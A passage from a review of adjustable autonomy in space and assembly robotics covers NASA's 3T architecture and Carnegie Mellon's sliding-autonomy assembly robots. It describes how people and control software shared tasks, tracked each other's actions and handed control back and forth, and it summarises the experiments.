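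The joint positions she commanded went through the same chain of skills as the sequencer's before reaching the motors, so the software could still stop her from driving a joint past its limit. This is safer than the lowest step of the 1997 scale, where a person's commands bypassed the architecture completely.

Kortenkamp and colleagues gave several reasons why a person might want to take over from the robot. The robot might lack the sensing to find an object, so the person would have to guide its hand there. The person might want practice, to be competent when it mattered. Or the arm might have gone to the wrong place without the control system detecting it. In this last case, a robot that could hand over control only at its own request would not do so, because it had not detected the error.

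The semi-autonomous question was the default for each primitive step, but users could change each step's setting separately. Someone who trusted the robot's arm movements but not its grasping could make the arm movements autonomous and keep the question for grasping. This has much the same effect as the breakpoints on the 1997 list. Users could also assign a whole task, such as the battery exchange, to a person or the robot, and the sequencer would set all the primitive steps within it to teleoperation or autonomous accordingly. The user then made one decision instead of answering a series of questions, and could still change the setting after the task had begun.

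At the top layer, the user chose the tasks for the session, and the planner produced a schedule with a default agent, start time and end time for each. She could change any of these and click "Replan", and the planner would display a new schedule that treated her changes as constraints. This was repeated until she was satisfied. For example, if she assigned the battery exchange to herself and moved it to a time before the bay was opened, the planner could change the agent but not the time, because a fixed condition required the bay to be open first. The group wanted the astronauts' preferences and experience to influence the plan without letting them remove a safety precaution.

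The planner could also schedule work that people and robots had to do at the same time, which a list of separate turns could not express. Its instruction for the crystals used a relation called "covers", which meant that the person watched the display the whole time the robot was handling them.

It is less clear how far users could change the plan after work started. According to the 1999 paper, a user can interrupt the planner during execution and have it replan, but the paper describes the interface's planning window as being for use before any task begins. A crew member who changed her mind halfway through may have had to use the step or joint controls instead.

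### The checklist display

To take over a step, the user needed to find out quickly what the robot was doing. The TaskBoard's checklist displayed this information from the sequencer. Each larger task had its own scrolling window, with one line for each step. The line showed the action, its settings, who was responsible for it, and whether it was pending, in progress, successful or failed. It also showed when the step started and how long it took.

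For a user taking over, the most useful entries in the checklist were probably the predicted and actual values. For each condition that a step should change, these showed what the software expected and what the sensors reported. For instance, when the gripper closes on the battery, a monitor compares the gap between its jaws with the width of the handle. If the handle is 20 millimetres wide and the jaws have closed to 3 millimetres, a user who sees both numbers can tell that the gripper missed the handle, not just that the step failed. By default, the sequencer retries the task after such an error, so she might let it do that instead of taking over.

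In Endsley's terms, the checklist helps the user perceive what has happened and, to some extent, understand it. The pending steps also show what the robot will do next. But the checklist relies on the robot's sensors, so if the arm goes to the wrong place and the sensors do not detect this, the predicted and actual values will still agree. The interface's three-dimensional animation used the same data, so it would probably also show the arm in the expected place. The user would need an independent view of the arm to notice the error.

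Completed lines could mislead in another way, because the software stopped updating a task's lines when the task ended and kept them as a record of that moment. If somebody knocked the battery over ten minutes later, the checklist would still show that the robot had set it down successfully.

### Finding out what the person changed

A robot that checked everything after each human step would rarely act on a wrong record, but it would spend much of its time checking. The 3T group tried several ways to reduce this work.

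In StationWorld, the robot checked only the states that recent actions were likely to have affected. After a manual grasp, for example, it checked its arms. This is quick, and it detected the fire extinguisher, but the programmer has to foresee each side effect when writing the procedure. If a user knocked a tool loose with the robot's elbow, the checks for grasping would miss it.

In an earlier phase of the project, the robot also scanned the work area with its cameras at regular intervals. A scan can find changes that nobody predicted, but it takes time, and the robot's record can become outdated between scans. Suppose the bay contains ten items and the cameras need three seconds to find each. Scanning all ten every five minutes uses a tenth of the robot's time, and an item's recorded position can still be almost five minutes old when the robot reaches for it.

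For the TaskBoard, Kortenkamp and colleagues replaced the scans with a procedure called "locate", which looked for an item when the robot needed it. The sequencer ran it if the item's recorded position was too old or if a step failed, since the item might have moved. With the numbers above, finding the battery would take three seconds, and its position would be current when the robot grasped it. The vision system then kept updating the handle's position as the arm approached, which corrected for small movements.

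Looking on demand seems the best of these for pick-and-place work, but it has two gaps. If a person has just moved an item, the robot may still treat its record of the item as fresh and discover the change only by failing. On a laboratory bench, the robot loses a few seconds, but the consequences are far worse if a failed grasp can drop a contaminated part. The robot also looks only for things it is about to use, so it might miss a spanner left in the arm's path or a bolt that someone loosened after the robot tightened it.

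Dorais and colleagues argued that a joint schedule reduces context registration problems because the people and the robot then have the same view of the work in progress. If the schedule shows that a person will handle the battery at noon, the software can plan to look for the battery afterwards. The schedule doesn't help with an unplanned takeover, when the record is most likely to be wrong.

The planner's developers originally designed it for adversarial situations, and Bonasso and colleagues explain that it can treat a person as an agent outside its control. It then checks how the person's actions might undo a condition the plan depends on, and adds steps to prevent this. The TaskBoard examples, however, show people only as cooperative agents with their own tasks. In 1997 the group hoped that a planner could also generate recovery steps for each situation, so that programmers would not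 have to anticipate every situation.

### Design for autonomy, then relax it

In 1999, Peter Bonasso summed up the group's experience in one rule: design the machine and its control software for full autonomy, then relax the autonomy at each level, starting with the highest. Since 1994, he and his colleagues had found that people needed to step in at every layer, and sometimes had to teleoperate machines that were supposed to run by themselves.

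In a 3T robot, relaxing autonomy at the top layer lets a person change the plan, at the middle layer perform steps, and at the lowest layer move the joints. The main argument for starting with full autonomy is that a robot working alone has to detect whether each of its actions has succeeded. Its programmers therefore have to write monitors for this, and the same monitors can then track a person's actions. Designers who start with teleoperation can rely on the operator to see whether an action worked, so they would have to add the monitors later.

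The rule can take a lot of effort to follow if people will always do most of the work, because the designers then automate steps that the robot will seldom perform. The TaskBoard's blanket suggests a version that takes less effort. The group could not automate the blanket's removal, but a camera monitor was enough to fit the step into the robot's sequence. For a handover, the robot has to recognise the result of a step, which it can sometimes do even if it couldn't carry out the step itself.

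The group first experimented with traded control in the sequencer and added the planner afterwards, so their own work did not go strictly from the top down either. The rule is better understood as advice on how to organise the software than as a history of how they built it.

The evidence for the approach consists of demonstrations, which showed that a sequencer can keep its place while a person does some of the steps. StationWorld was a simulation, and Kortenkamp and colleagues called the work preliminary. The TaskBoard went further by connecting all three layers to a real arm and cameras. Neither paper reports a controlled user study, which leaves open how well people cope with the sequencer's questions and displays. The papers also don't compare the semi-autonomous setting with plain teleoperation, measure how long people took to get oriented when they took over, or count how often the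 robot resumed with a wrong record. The interface designers assumed that users would have a good deal of training.

### Putting the quick layer on top

All of this assumes that the person and the robot are working on the same job. A household robot may be halfway through one task when somebody asks it to do another. In *LAAIR*, Jiang, Walker and colleagues (2018) argued that 3T and similar architectures are badly suited to this because their top layer is a planner for long-term goals. They wanted a layer that could respond to people immediately.

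LAAIR therefore puts a reactive module above the planner. This module is typically a state machine, a set of situations with rules for moving between them. For a routine job, it runs the robot's skills directly. For a job it cannot break down in advance, it sends a goal to the planner, supervises the plan and can interrupt it if a person approaches. The middle layer of ATLANTIS, Gat's three-layer architecture, also called the planner when needed, but according to Jiang and colleagues, the planner still made the main decisions.

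A Toyota service robot ran a version of the system in the 2018 RoboCup@Home competition, in which robots do household tasks. One skill ran constantly to detect a tap on the robot's wrist. A tap started a dialogue in which the robot could accept a new task. The robot could interpret requests for 32 kinds of task, such as finding a person or delivering an object.

LAAIR differs less from 3T in how people take over than in how they give the robot new tasks. A TaskBoard user who wanted to stop the arm went straight to the sequencer, without waiting for the planner. In StationWorld, the user even gave the sequencer a new task directly when she told the robot to empty its right arm. LAAIR's advantage would be a single module that decides, at any moment, whether a person's request should take priority over the current plan. Jiang and colleagues had not yet shown this advantage in practice. They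 left the handling of interruptions to future work and reported no response times. Their robot took requests from people but did not let them perform its steps, so the case study did not test whether it could resume a task that someone else had partly done.

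## 3T in operation: the shuttle arm, life support and written procedures

The 3T group chose the TaskBoard job to suit their robot. From 1996 they also tried the software on operations that other people were responsible for, starting with the space shuttle's robot arm. Astronauts used this six-jointed arm, about 15 metres long, to release and retrieve satellites. They controlled it from the rear of the flight deck with two hand controllers and panels of switches, while flight controllers on the ground monitored the work for faults.

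NASA wanted to move some of the flight controllers' work on board the shuttle. *Using a Robot Control Architecture to Automate Space Shuttle Operations* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Whitney, 1997) describes an assistant for the arm's crew that used the lower two layers of 3T. It had to track the crew's steps and detect arm faults, wrong settings and missed steps. The software could not move the real arm until NASA upgraded the shuttle's computers, so the first version only monitored operations.

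### Following astronauts from telemetry

The crew tested the arm before using it. In one test, an astronaut drove each joint separately in both directions while watching its speed on a meter. The group first wrote this test as a procedure that 3T could run alone. The sequencer chose a joint and a direction, one skill drove the joint, and an event monitor waited up to 15 seconds for a joint to move. The monitor reported which joint had moved, in which direction, and whether it had stalled or responded sluggishly.

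For the manual version, the group kept the monitor and replaced the driving skill with a message, as in StationWorld. The StationWorld sequencer waited for one particular grasp, but this one accepted the joints in any order and updated its list from the monitor's reports. The crew wanted a monitor that did not intrude on people who already knew the job.

When the sequencer starts a procedure itself, it has a record of the start. On flights STS-80 in November 1996 and STS-82 in February 1997, the astronauts started the procedures without knowing that software on the ground was following them. The software used telemetry, the measurements that the shuttle radioed to Earth. Dorais and colleagues report that the group wrote extra monitors to detect signs in the telemetry that the crew had begun each procedure. For the joint test, one such sign might be the mode switch moving to "single".

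The sequencer could handle many gaps in the telemetry because it checked before each step whether the step's intended result already held. If an astronaut moved a switch during a gap, the new position appeared in the data when contact returned, and the sequencer could go on to the next step. If a monitor timed out after 15 seconds, the sequencer tried the step again, up to twice, so a single step could outlast a gap of about 45 seconds. The larger procedure could then start the step again. When a crew skipped a procedure, the software could probably catch up from signs that the next one had begun.

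The group reported that the software kept its place despite lost data and skipped procedures, but gave no count of the steps it missed or misreported. Keeping its place is easier than detecting an omission. If an astronaut drives a joint out and back while data is being lost, the arm ends where it began, and the later telemetry looks the same as if the astronaut had skipped the test. This doesn't matter for a program that only follows the crew, but one that reports missed steps must either raise some false alarms after such gaps or overlook some real omissions.

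The assistant has 35 procedures and 75 skills. Building it took five staff-months of work over two months, including one staff-month spent learning the job from a flight controller with eight years' experience. The project gives some support to Bonasso's rule of designing for autonomy and then relaxing it, since the group made a tracking program mainly by replacing the actions in autonomous procedures. The group also already had 3T, the arm simulator and the data connections when it started.

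In spring 1997 the group demonstrated the assistant's teleoperated, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes on the simulator to astronauts trained on the arm. The astronauts generally liked it, but autonomous operation required a computer upgrade that was still some time away, so they asked for the teleoperation interface first. A year later, the group showed them a display with the task list, the expected switch and mode settings, and a three-dimensional view of the shuttle and the arm. According to Dorais and colleagues, the crew considered this the best set of tools for both shuttle arm work and the assembly of the space station.

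The astronauts kept control throughout. An astronaut who saw a difference between the expected and actual settings could correct the switch or ignore the display, so a mistake by the software would usually do little harm. The astronauts on the two flights did not know about the software and could not respond to its advice, so the flights tested only whether it could follow a crew.

### Gas control for a crew of four

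In autumn 1997, 3T took control of life support equipment for four people spending 91 days in a sealed chamber at Johnson Space Center. Wheat in a separate chamber turned carbon dioxide into enough oxygen for one of them, and physical and chemical equipment regenerated oxygen for the other three. Burning the crew's solid waste in an incinerator used oxygen and produced more carbon dioxide for the wheat.

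3T moved the gases between the chambers, an airlock and several tanks. Its planner divided the stored oxygen between the crew and the incinerator, and scheduled the airlock, which both the incinerator and the wheat crop needed. The sequencer kept the gas concentrations near their target values and responded to faults. The skills operated the hardware and stored the data.

The system ran round the clock for 73 days, according to Dorais and colleagues. Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, give its dates as 6 October to 19 December, which is 75 days. In earlier tests, engineers had worked in two shifts and spent at least 16 hours a day at the life-support control workstation, or 112 hours a week. Their work with 3T comes to much less:

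| Task | Time reported | Average hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Routine shift work | 6–8 hours a week | 6–8 |
| Waste incineration | 6 hours, every 4 days | 10.5 |
| Harvest | 3 hours, every 16–20 days | 1.1–1.3 |
| Total | | about 18–20 |

This is a reduction of more than 80 per cent, but the comparison is not controlled. The earlier tests used different equipment, and nobody measured how long the 1997 equipment took to run by hand. The older figure is also for a life-support workstation, while the newer one is for gas transfer alone. The total leaves out the time the software's developers spent on it. Ground controllers still watched over the crew 24 hours a day, and the crew spent about an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair. Automation probably accounts for much of the saving at the workstation, but the test did not measure its share.

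People still calibrated sensors, adjusted the control strategies and reconnected the data links when the incinerator started. They also copied data logs to a central computer by hand three times a week. When nutrient leaching killed some of the wheat, they planted more and corrected the nutrients.

### Manual commands that the software left alone

A person could replace any layer of the gas control system. An engineer could take over from the planner and choose the control strategy, or take over from the sequencer and decide the order of the control actions. At the lowest layer, engineers could command the gas hardware directly. This also helped the group build the system from the bottom up, because people could do the work of the upper layers until that software was ready.

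A robot arm can usually stop while a person takes over, but life support has to keep running because the crew needs air. The group therefore let an engineer suspend part of the automation and leave the rest on. For example, she could turn off automatic control of the carbon dioxide and redirect the gas by hand, while the oxygen stayed under automatic control. Depending on the job, she could suspend a single procedure or a whole subsystem.

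While manual control was active, the software did not overwrite the engineer's commands. Otherwise, a control loop could undo them within moments. Suppose she stops the flow of carbon dioxide into the plant chamber because colleagues are about to enter it. The wheat keeps absorbing the gas, and its concentration falls below the target. The loop then reopens the valve while people are inside, because its readings alone don't distinguish her decision from a fault.

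The engineer's commands went through 3T, and its monitors kept running, so the software had a record of what she did and could still raise an alarm. The system also adjusted when someone took a sensor out of service for calibration. If it needed a measurement that no sensor could provide, it prompted the engineers to enter the laboratory result. These measures deal with much of the context registration problem, although an engineer could still enter a wrong result.

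### A year of water recovery

The group next used 3T to control a system that turned waste water into drinking water. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, describes a test without a crew that ran from 2001 to 2002. Microbes removed organic compounds and ammonia, a fine filter under high pressure removed salts, an evaporator recovered water from the leftover brine, and a final stage purified the water further. The control software handled about 200 sensors and actuators.

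Freed and colleagues report that the software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, or 98.75 per cent of the test period. This is better read as the share of time the software was working, because the engineers kept someone in the laboratory overnight for the first three months. The total may also leave out periods when the hardware was stopped, since 6,768 hours is only 282 days and the test lasted about a year. The staff had to halt the system about 25 times.

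After three months, the engineers decided to let it run unattended overnight. Each week, one engineer checked it remotely three or four times a day, including weekends, and came in when necessary.

Some manual work conflicted with the safety functions. Halfway through the test, engineers began clearing individual tubes in the microbial unit by hand, which often lowered the pressure enough to trigger an automatic shutdown. The 3T group added a control that let the engineers announce this work. For the next 20 minutes, low pressure triggered only a warning. The automatic shutdown then came back on by itself, so nobody had to remember to restore it. During those 20 minutes, though, someone would have had to respond to the warning if there was a real loss of pressure.

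A more serious problem occurred about every six weeks, when faulty data from the centre's network stopped the sequencer from communicating with the skills. About an hour later, the communications server crashed and made the skills crash too. The pumps and valves stayed at their last settings, with neither a person nor the software in control. This always happened between the engineers' last check at night and the staff's arrival six hours later. Once, a pump drained a tank and pushed air into the final purification stage. Another time, high-pressure air ruined the filter membranes.

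The group fixed this in the skill layer. If the skills received nothing from the sequencer for a set time, such as five minutes, they put their equipment into a safe state. For example, the evaporator switched off its heaters, and the microbial unit cut itself off from the other units and stopped the pumps that fed and emptied it. The sequencer can't protect the equipment once it has stopped communicating with the skills, so the layer below it has to trigger the safe state.

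The frequent halts also made restarting important. The software saved its state every 30 seconds. After a halt, the sequencer compared the saved state with the current positions of the valves and pumps and worked out where to continue. If the filter had stopped 20 minutes into a phase, the sequencer corrected any valve that had moved, set the phase timer to 20 minutes and carried on. It could skip any step whose result was already in place, as it had when following the shuttle crews.

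Once the engineers trusted the system, they rarely looked at it, and when something went wrong they needed a long time to work out what had happened. The group put a diagram of the equipment on the engineers' office computers, showing tank levels and pump speeds, with more detail on request. The engineers could also plot past readings and look up the control rules. Freed and colleagues do not say how much faster the engineers understood a fault with these displays.

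### Several people and one control system

The water engineers told one another about manual work by telephone and email, which can lead to dangerous misunderstandings. Suppose one engineer closes a valve to replace a filter, while another, at home, sees the flow drop and turns up the pump. Each command makes sense given what that engineer knows. Recording manual commands in the control software doesn't prevent this unless the second engineer also finds out about them.

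*Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*, by Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues, proposed giving each crew member a software assistant to deal with the control systems and with other people's assistants. If a pump failed, the assistant would decide whether its user needed to know, based mainly on the user's current role. If so, it would choose a sound, an email or an on-screen message, depending on whether the user was online and how they preferred to be told. The user's preferences could not block a notice that their role required.

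Another part of the assistant would manage commands by checking whether a person had authority over the equipment, resolving conflicts with other people and suspending any automatic task that would interfere. The proposal based a person's authority on how much of the system a command would affect, so someone might be allowed to adjust one subsystem but not to change the whole plant. Only one person or program could hold a role at a time, and the planner or the crew could reassign it.

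The assistants would also track manual work so that the planner could adjust the schedule. If someone worked through the computer, the assistant would have direct evidence of what they had done. Otherwise, it would infer this from their location and planned tasks, which is weaker evidence because a person can stand beside a filter without changing it.

A first prototype for the water laboratory covered notification, location and task status. The work on command authority was still preliminary in 2002, so the group had not yet shown that their rules could prevent a conflict like the one over the pump.

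### Handing over a written procedure

Astronauts and flight controllers already work from written procedures. In the 2008 paper *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues used these procedures to pass work from people to software one step at a time. The space station's electronic procedures contained instructions for a person, who carried them out on separate displays. So that software could carry them out too, the group added the exact command or measurement, the conditions that must hold before a step, and the effects that show the step has worked. Much of this had never been in the procedures, because crews learned it in training.

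The author of a procedure marks each instruction as manual, automated or suitable for either. Before running the procedure, the user chooses one of three settings for each step or instruction:

- **Manual:** the person does the work and tells the software when it is finished.
- **Consent:** the software asks for permission and then does the work.
- **Automated:** the software does the work as soon as the conditions hold.

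An instruction with no setting of its own inherits its step's setting, and a step with none inherits the setting of the whole procedure. The group based this scheme on its shuttle arm software, in which each primitive step had one method for the person and another for the machine.

NASA has to certify its procedures, and recertifying them after each change is expensive. Here the procedure includes both the manual and automated methods from the start, so its text stays the same when software takes over a step from a person. A crew could begin with every step manual, then automate the routine measurements a few months later while keeping manual control of the commands that change the power supply. They could also return an automated step to manual control in unusual circumstances.

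The system is less flexible than the TaskBoard once work has started, because users choose the settings beforehand. If the user refuses consent, the software stops the procedure and exits instead of letting her do that step herself. For a manual step, the software relies on her to report that she has finished, a report the StationWorld monitors had made unnecessary. The next automated step may catch a mistake when it checks its conditions, but only if those conditions include whatever she forgot.

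The group tested the system on a detailed simulation of the space station's power supply, in which a switch tripped and cut off the equipment it served. They ran the 16-step fault procedure once with a person doing every step and once with eight steps automated. Both runs succeeded. The second seemed faster, probably because the person no longer had to find the right display for each measurement, but the group called their timing evidence anecdotal.

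They also wrote 16 procedures for a person supervising Centaur, a humanoid robot with a wheeled base, and had tried five of them by the time they published the paper. In one, the software waits for the supervisor to confirm that the base is available, then sends the commands to move it. Both trials showed that people and software could share a procedure, but neither measured whether users made fewer mistakes.

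### Why spacecraft managers distrusted such software

Freed and colleagues wrote that most NASA mission managers considered this kind of software an unacceptable risk and chose not to fly it. They found the managers' reasons understandable. Such a program's decision-making is hard to inspect, and testing it in every situation that might arise is even harder. Researchers often write the software to try new ideas, so it may not meet the quality standards for flight. If engineers write it for one mission instead, that mission is the first to depend on it. An airline pilot can take over from a faulty autopilot or abandon the flight, but mission controllers usually can't do either with a distant spacecraft.

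One proposed remedy was better checking. Some faults occur only when two parts of a program run in a particular order, which ordinary testing may never produce. Freed's *Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems*, an earlier draft of the paper, cites a case in which an automated search of possible event orders found five such errors that extensive testing had missed. In a later experiment on software for K9, a prototype rover, several analysis tools found more errors than ordinary testing did, especially errors of this kind.

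These tools cannot correct a wrong description of the spacecraft. Programmers usually write that description, although the engineers who built the pumps and valves know that equipment better. Freed and colleagues therefore wanted engineers to describe their equipment in notations they already used, which the control software could read directly. The engineers could then inspect the description themselves. No mission had yet tested the approach in full.

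They also proposed extending the software's authority in small steps. Many spacecraft carry out a list of commands at fixed times. A manager might first let the software adjust the times, then reorder the commands, then choose the method for reaching a goal, and finally choose which goals to pursue. At each stage, the manager could watch how the software behaved before giving it more freedom.

Their other main remedy was long use in less critical settings, and the water test supports it. The network failure occurred about once every six weeks, so a two-week trial would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of revealing it. Over a year, the group saw it repeatedly and added a safeguard. But engineers could drive to the test site, where a ruined membrane could be repaired without losing a mission. The test's reliability figures also come from a paper that members of the 3T group helped to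 write.

Freed warned that automating in small steps can cost more than the old arrangement until people can leave a post altogether. For the first three months of the water test, NASA had both the new software and someone watching it at night.

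## Carnegie Mellon's assembly robots: when a team should ask for help

In NASA's tests of 3T, the people on duty watched a single robot or plant. Roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University wanted one operator to oversee a whole team of robots, and eventually a few operators on Earth to oversee many teams building solar power arrays in orbit. Nobody can follow that many robots at once, so the robots have to recognise when they need help and call for it.

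The group began with three robots that docked both ends of a hanging beam. Brookshire, Singh and Simmons compared teleoperation, full autonomy and sliding autonomy on that task in *Preliminary Results in Sliding Autonomy for Assembly by Coordinated Teams* (2004). The same robots then took on a longer job as part of the DIRA and Trestle projects, building a square from four beams and four connectors. Sellner, Heger and colleagues described this work in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (2006).

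### Three robots and one pair of cameras

The connectors, or nodes, stood on casters and rolled easily, as a rough imitation of conditions in space. A robot that pushed a beam into a loose node would push the node away, so the job took three robots:

- **The Crane** lowered a hollow frame over a node to hold it still.
- **The Mobile Manipulator**, an arm on a wheeled base, held a beam with an electromagnet and pushed its end into the node.
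- **The Roving Eye** carried a pair of cameras and located the parts by the bar codes on them. The other two robots had no cameras of their own.

To build one side of the square, the Crane braced a node and the Mobile Manipulator inserted one end of the beam. The Crane and the Roving Eye then moved to the other end, and the robots repeated the process. Without human help, a side took 7.3 minutes on average, and the robots completed three sides out of four.

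Their software, Syndicate, descends from 3T and uses a version of its skill manager. The design includes a planner, but the group had not built it yet. The sequencer therefore followed a fixed order of tasks. It could retry a failed task but not look for another way to reach the goal.

Syndicate extends 3T mainly by letting each layer communicate with the same layer on the other robots. During docking, the Roving Eye's skills send a stream of positions to the Mobile Manipulator's skills, so the arm steers using another robot's cameras. The sequencers also coordinate, for example to keep the Roving Eye from leaving for the next corner while the arm still needs it.

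### Giving a person the action or the monitoring

Like 3T, the system built by Sellner and colleagues separates acting from monitoring. It does this in the sequencer itself and lets a person perform either part. Nearly every task has an action part, which moves the robot, and a monitoring part, which detects failures and determines when the task is finished.

The robot is good at docking a beam but less good at monitoring the docking. The gap between beam and node is about the same size as the errors in the Roving Eye's measurements, so the software sometimes can't tell whether the beam is fully in. A person can look for other clues in the video, so she takes over the monitoring and judges whether the beam has docked or jammed while the robot keeps pushing.

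The camera search works the other way round. When the Roving Eye loses sight of a bar code, its software scans the area in a fixed grid. A person who understands the scene can point the camera at a likely place much sooner, but she can't easily tell when the software has recognised the bar code. So she moves the camera and the software monitors the search. She controls only the unit that turns and tilts the cameras, while the robot's wheels stay under automatic control.

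Monitoring also keeps the other robots coordinated with her. Suppose she uses the Crane to brace a node, moving it by any route she likes. The Roving Eye tracks the Crane while she works, and when it detects that the brace is in place, the Mobile Manipulator approaches with the beam.

This only works if she does the task that the software expects. If she undoes an earlier step or does several tasks in a different order, the robots lose their coordination, and there is no planner to work out how to continue from where she stopped. Looking back on five years of the project in *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*, Simmons, Singh and colleagues noted that she might also have given up, or finished the task in a way that breaks a condition the next step depends on. Their software assumed that she had completed the task and done nothing else. This is the context registration problem again,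 and here it can affect three robots at once.

### Who should make the next attempt

To decide when the robot should ask for help, Sellner and colleagues had the software estimate how long the task would take if the robot made the next attempt, and how long if the person did. It compared these estimates at the start of a task and again after every failure, using records of how the robot and that operator had performed before. A simpler rule would have been for the robot to try twice and then ask for help.

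Let T be the expected time to finish the task, R the expected time if the robot tries next, and H the expected time if the person does. Then:

T = min(R, H)

R = p s + (1 − p)(f + T′)

Here p is the probability that the robot's next attempt succeeds, s is the average length of a successful attempt, f is the average length of a failed one, and T′ is the expected time still needed after a failed attempt. The formula for H is the same but uses the person's figures. The values of p, s and f depend on the number of earlier failures, because in the group's data a failure was a good predictor of further failures. Failed attempts also often took much longer than successful ones, so the formula uses separate times for them.

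An invented example shows how the rule works. The robot's first attempt at docking succeeds with probability 0.8 and its second with probability 0.4. A successful attempt takes 60 seconds and a failed one takes 120. The operator always succeeds in h seconds and takes over after two robot failures, if not sooner.

It is easiest to start with the later decision. After one failure, a second robot attempt has an expected time of

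0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × (120 + h) = 96 + 0.6h

If h is 150, this comes to 186 seconds, so the robot should ask the operator, who needs only 150. The expected time for the whole task, if the robot tries first and then asks, is

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (120 + 150) = 102

This is less than 150, so the robot should try once before asking. A second attempt saves time only if 96 + 0.6h < h, which means h must exceed 240 seconds. By the same reasoning, the first attempt saves time only if h exceeds 90 seconds.

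| Operator's time, h | Best plan | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 80 s | Ask her at once | 80 s |
| 150 s | Robot tries once, then asks | 102 s |
| 300 s | Robot tries twice, then asks | 127 s |

All three rows could describe the same operator. Suppose docking takes her 80 seconds. If she has been watching, she can start immediately. If she has been busy elsewhere and needs 70 seconds to understand the situation, the robot should try once first, and if she needs 220 seconds, it should try twice. When the robot should ask therefore depends on both how quickly she can understand the situation and how well she can control the arm.

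Estimating the numbers is harder than using them, because a new operator gets faster with practice and her past average makes her seem slower than she now is. The group fitted a logarithmic learning curve to her times and used the next point on the curve as the estimate. Once she had done the task about 15 to 20 times and her times had levelled off, the software used her average instead.

The software assumed that any attempt later than those on record was certain to succeed, and would take as long as the last successful attempts it had data for. Sellner and colleagues argued that this hardly matters with enough data, because the robot rarely gets that far. It can matter a good deal with little data. If the robot in the example had never made a third attempt, the software would assume that a third attempt succeeds in 60 seconds. A second attempt would then seem to take 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × (120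 + 60) = 132 seconds, and the robot would try again when it should ask for help.

### When the rule goes wrong

Operators rarely gave up control voluntarily, so the software counted an attempt as a failure if it took much longer than usual, and could then reclaim the task. It had no good way to handle an operator who wanted to give a task back. If its records showed that she was faster than the robot, it repeated the comparison and returned control to her. Unless its estimates for her and the robot were close, she would have to refuse many times before the records changed enough for the robot to get the task. Sellner and colleagues considered letting her force the robot to make the next attempt, or letting her declare that she would not do the task at all.

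Handovers also distorted the records, because the software counted giving up control as a failure and started timing the other party from that moment. If the robot got a beam nearly all the way in before it jammed, and the operator freed it in ten seconds, the software would record that she had docked the beam in ten seconds. The robot would then ask her for help too readily in future.

The software did not track the operator's workload either, so several robots could ask for help at once and then wait while she dealt with them one by one. If a task takes her 150 seconds but she must first spend 150 on another robot, it will be finished after 300 seconds. The robot in the example should then make a second attempt, but the software would still estimate 150 seconds and ask for help. The group proposed adding the time for her other waiting tasks to the estimate.

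The rule also compares only time. In the nuclear example, the hour it took to recover a dropped part could go into the formula as the length of a failure. Damage to equipment is harder to include. Sellner and colleagues considered a full cost model covering labour, hardware and repairs, but left it for later.

### Answering calls or watching throughout

The group's first experiment compared four ways of building one side of the square: teleoperation, full autonomy, sliding autonomy with system initiative, and sliding autonomy with mixed initiative. With system initiative, the operator's screen and video were off and she worked on something else until a sound alerted her. With mixed initiative, she watched the whole time, and the researchers told her to take over any task she thought she could finish faster.

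The researchers had hoped to recruit operators from outside the project, but after 14 hours of training, novices still took three times as long as experts, so two project members served as the operators. Each did 48 trials in random order: 12 by teleoperation, 16 with system initiative and 20 with mixed initiative. The robots also did 24 trials alone. For teleoperation, the operator sat with her back to the robots. She saw video from one of the Roving Eye's cameras and a computer drawing of the parts, and steered with a knob that she could push, pull and twist.

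In successful trials, teleoperation took 729–911 seconds per side, compared with 437–492 seconds for the other three modes. The robots alone succeeded in 75 per cent of trials and the teleoperators in 96 per cent. Success generally rose with the amount of human involvement.

Each of these two groups had 24 trials, so the percentages represent six failures for the robots and one for the teleoperators. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so the percentages are uncertain. If they are right, and the four sides of a structure succeed or fail independently, the robots alone would complete the whole structure without a fatal failure 32 per cent of the time, and the teleoperators 85 per cent.

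One operator's success rate with system initiative was no better than the robots' own. Sellner and colleagues point out that this mode helps only with failures that the robots can detect. If a beam jams but the software records a good docking, it never calls her. With mixed initiative, she might notice the jam herself. She was slightly slower in that mode than with system initiative, perhaps because she stepped in when the robots would have been faster, though the difference was not statistically significant.

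Both operators also rated their workload on a NASA questionnaire covering factors like mental demand, effort and frustration. Teleoperation scored about twice as high as sliding autonomy. Under system initiative, one operator reported a low workload and the other found it frustrating. This is probably because the expected-time rule gives more work to a faster operator. The robots may call a skilled operator again just as she gets back to her other task, while a slower one may wait on call and rarely hear from them.

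Sellner and colleagues therefore often preferred mixed initiative for very skilled operators, since it gives these operators more control over their workload. They preferred system initiative when a few operators had many teams to look after and the robots could reliably detect their own errors. Simmons and colleagues later wrote that operators who only answered calls for help had a much lower workload, which fits the first operator's answers better than the second's.

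Heger and Singh (2006), in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, also concluded that sliding autonomy was nearly as fast as full autonomy and nearly as reliable as teleoperation. The main weakness of the evidence from the square is that both operators had worked on the system, so they knew how the robots tended to fail, unlike an ordinary operator. In the worked example, an operator who took three times as long as the expert would need 450 seconds instead of 150. The robot should then try twice before calling her, so she would add less to the team.

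A larger experiment supports the idea that robots should call for help. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (2007), Goodrich, McLain and colleagues asked 16 people to guide a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. Sometimes they steered it directly, and sometimes they set waypoints and let it drive itself. The robot occasionally got stuck, and people were significantly slower to deal with this when it had been driving itself. The difference disappeared when a sound and a flashing icon alerted them. Goodrich and colleagues warned that automatic changes of autonomy could lose their value if they happened too often without good reason, much as people stop trusting an alarm that goes off too often.

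### What to replay when the operator returns

By the time an operator answers a call, the robot has already failed. A beam resting crookedly against a node may have slipped, or it may have arrived at the wrong angle, and a live picture doesn't show which. The group therefore had the system keep a recording of the last few seconds and replay it to the operator. The second experiment tested how long the replay should be and which views it should include.

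Thirty-two people read a description of the task and saw one example of each of seven types of error. They then played a video game, as a substitute for other work. Between games, they watched a replay of an attempted docking and chose the error that had made the robot ask for help. The replay was a still picture or lasted 5, 10 or 20 seconds, and it used one of four displays:

- The video from one of the Roving Eye's cameras.
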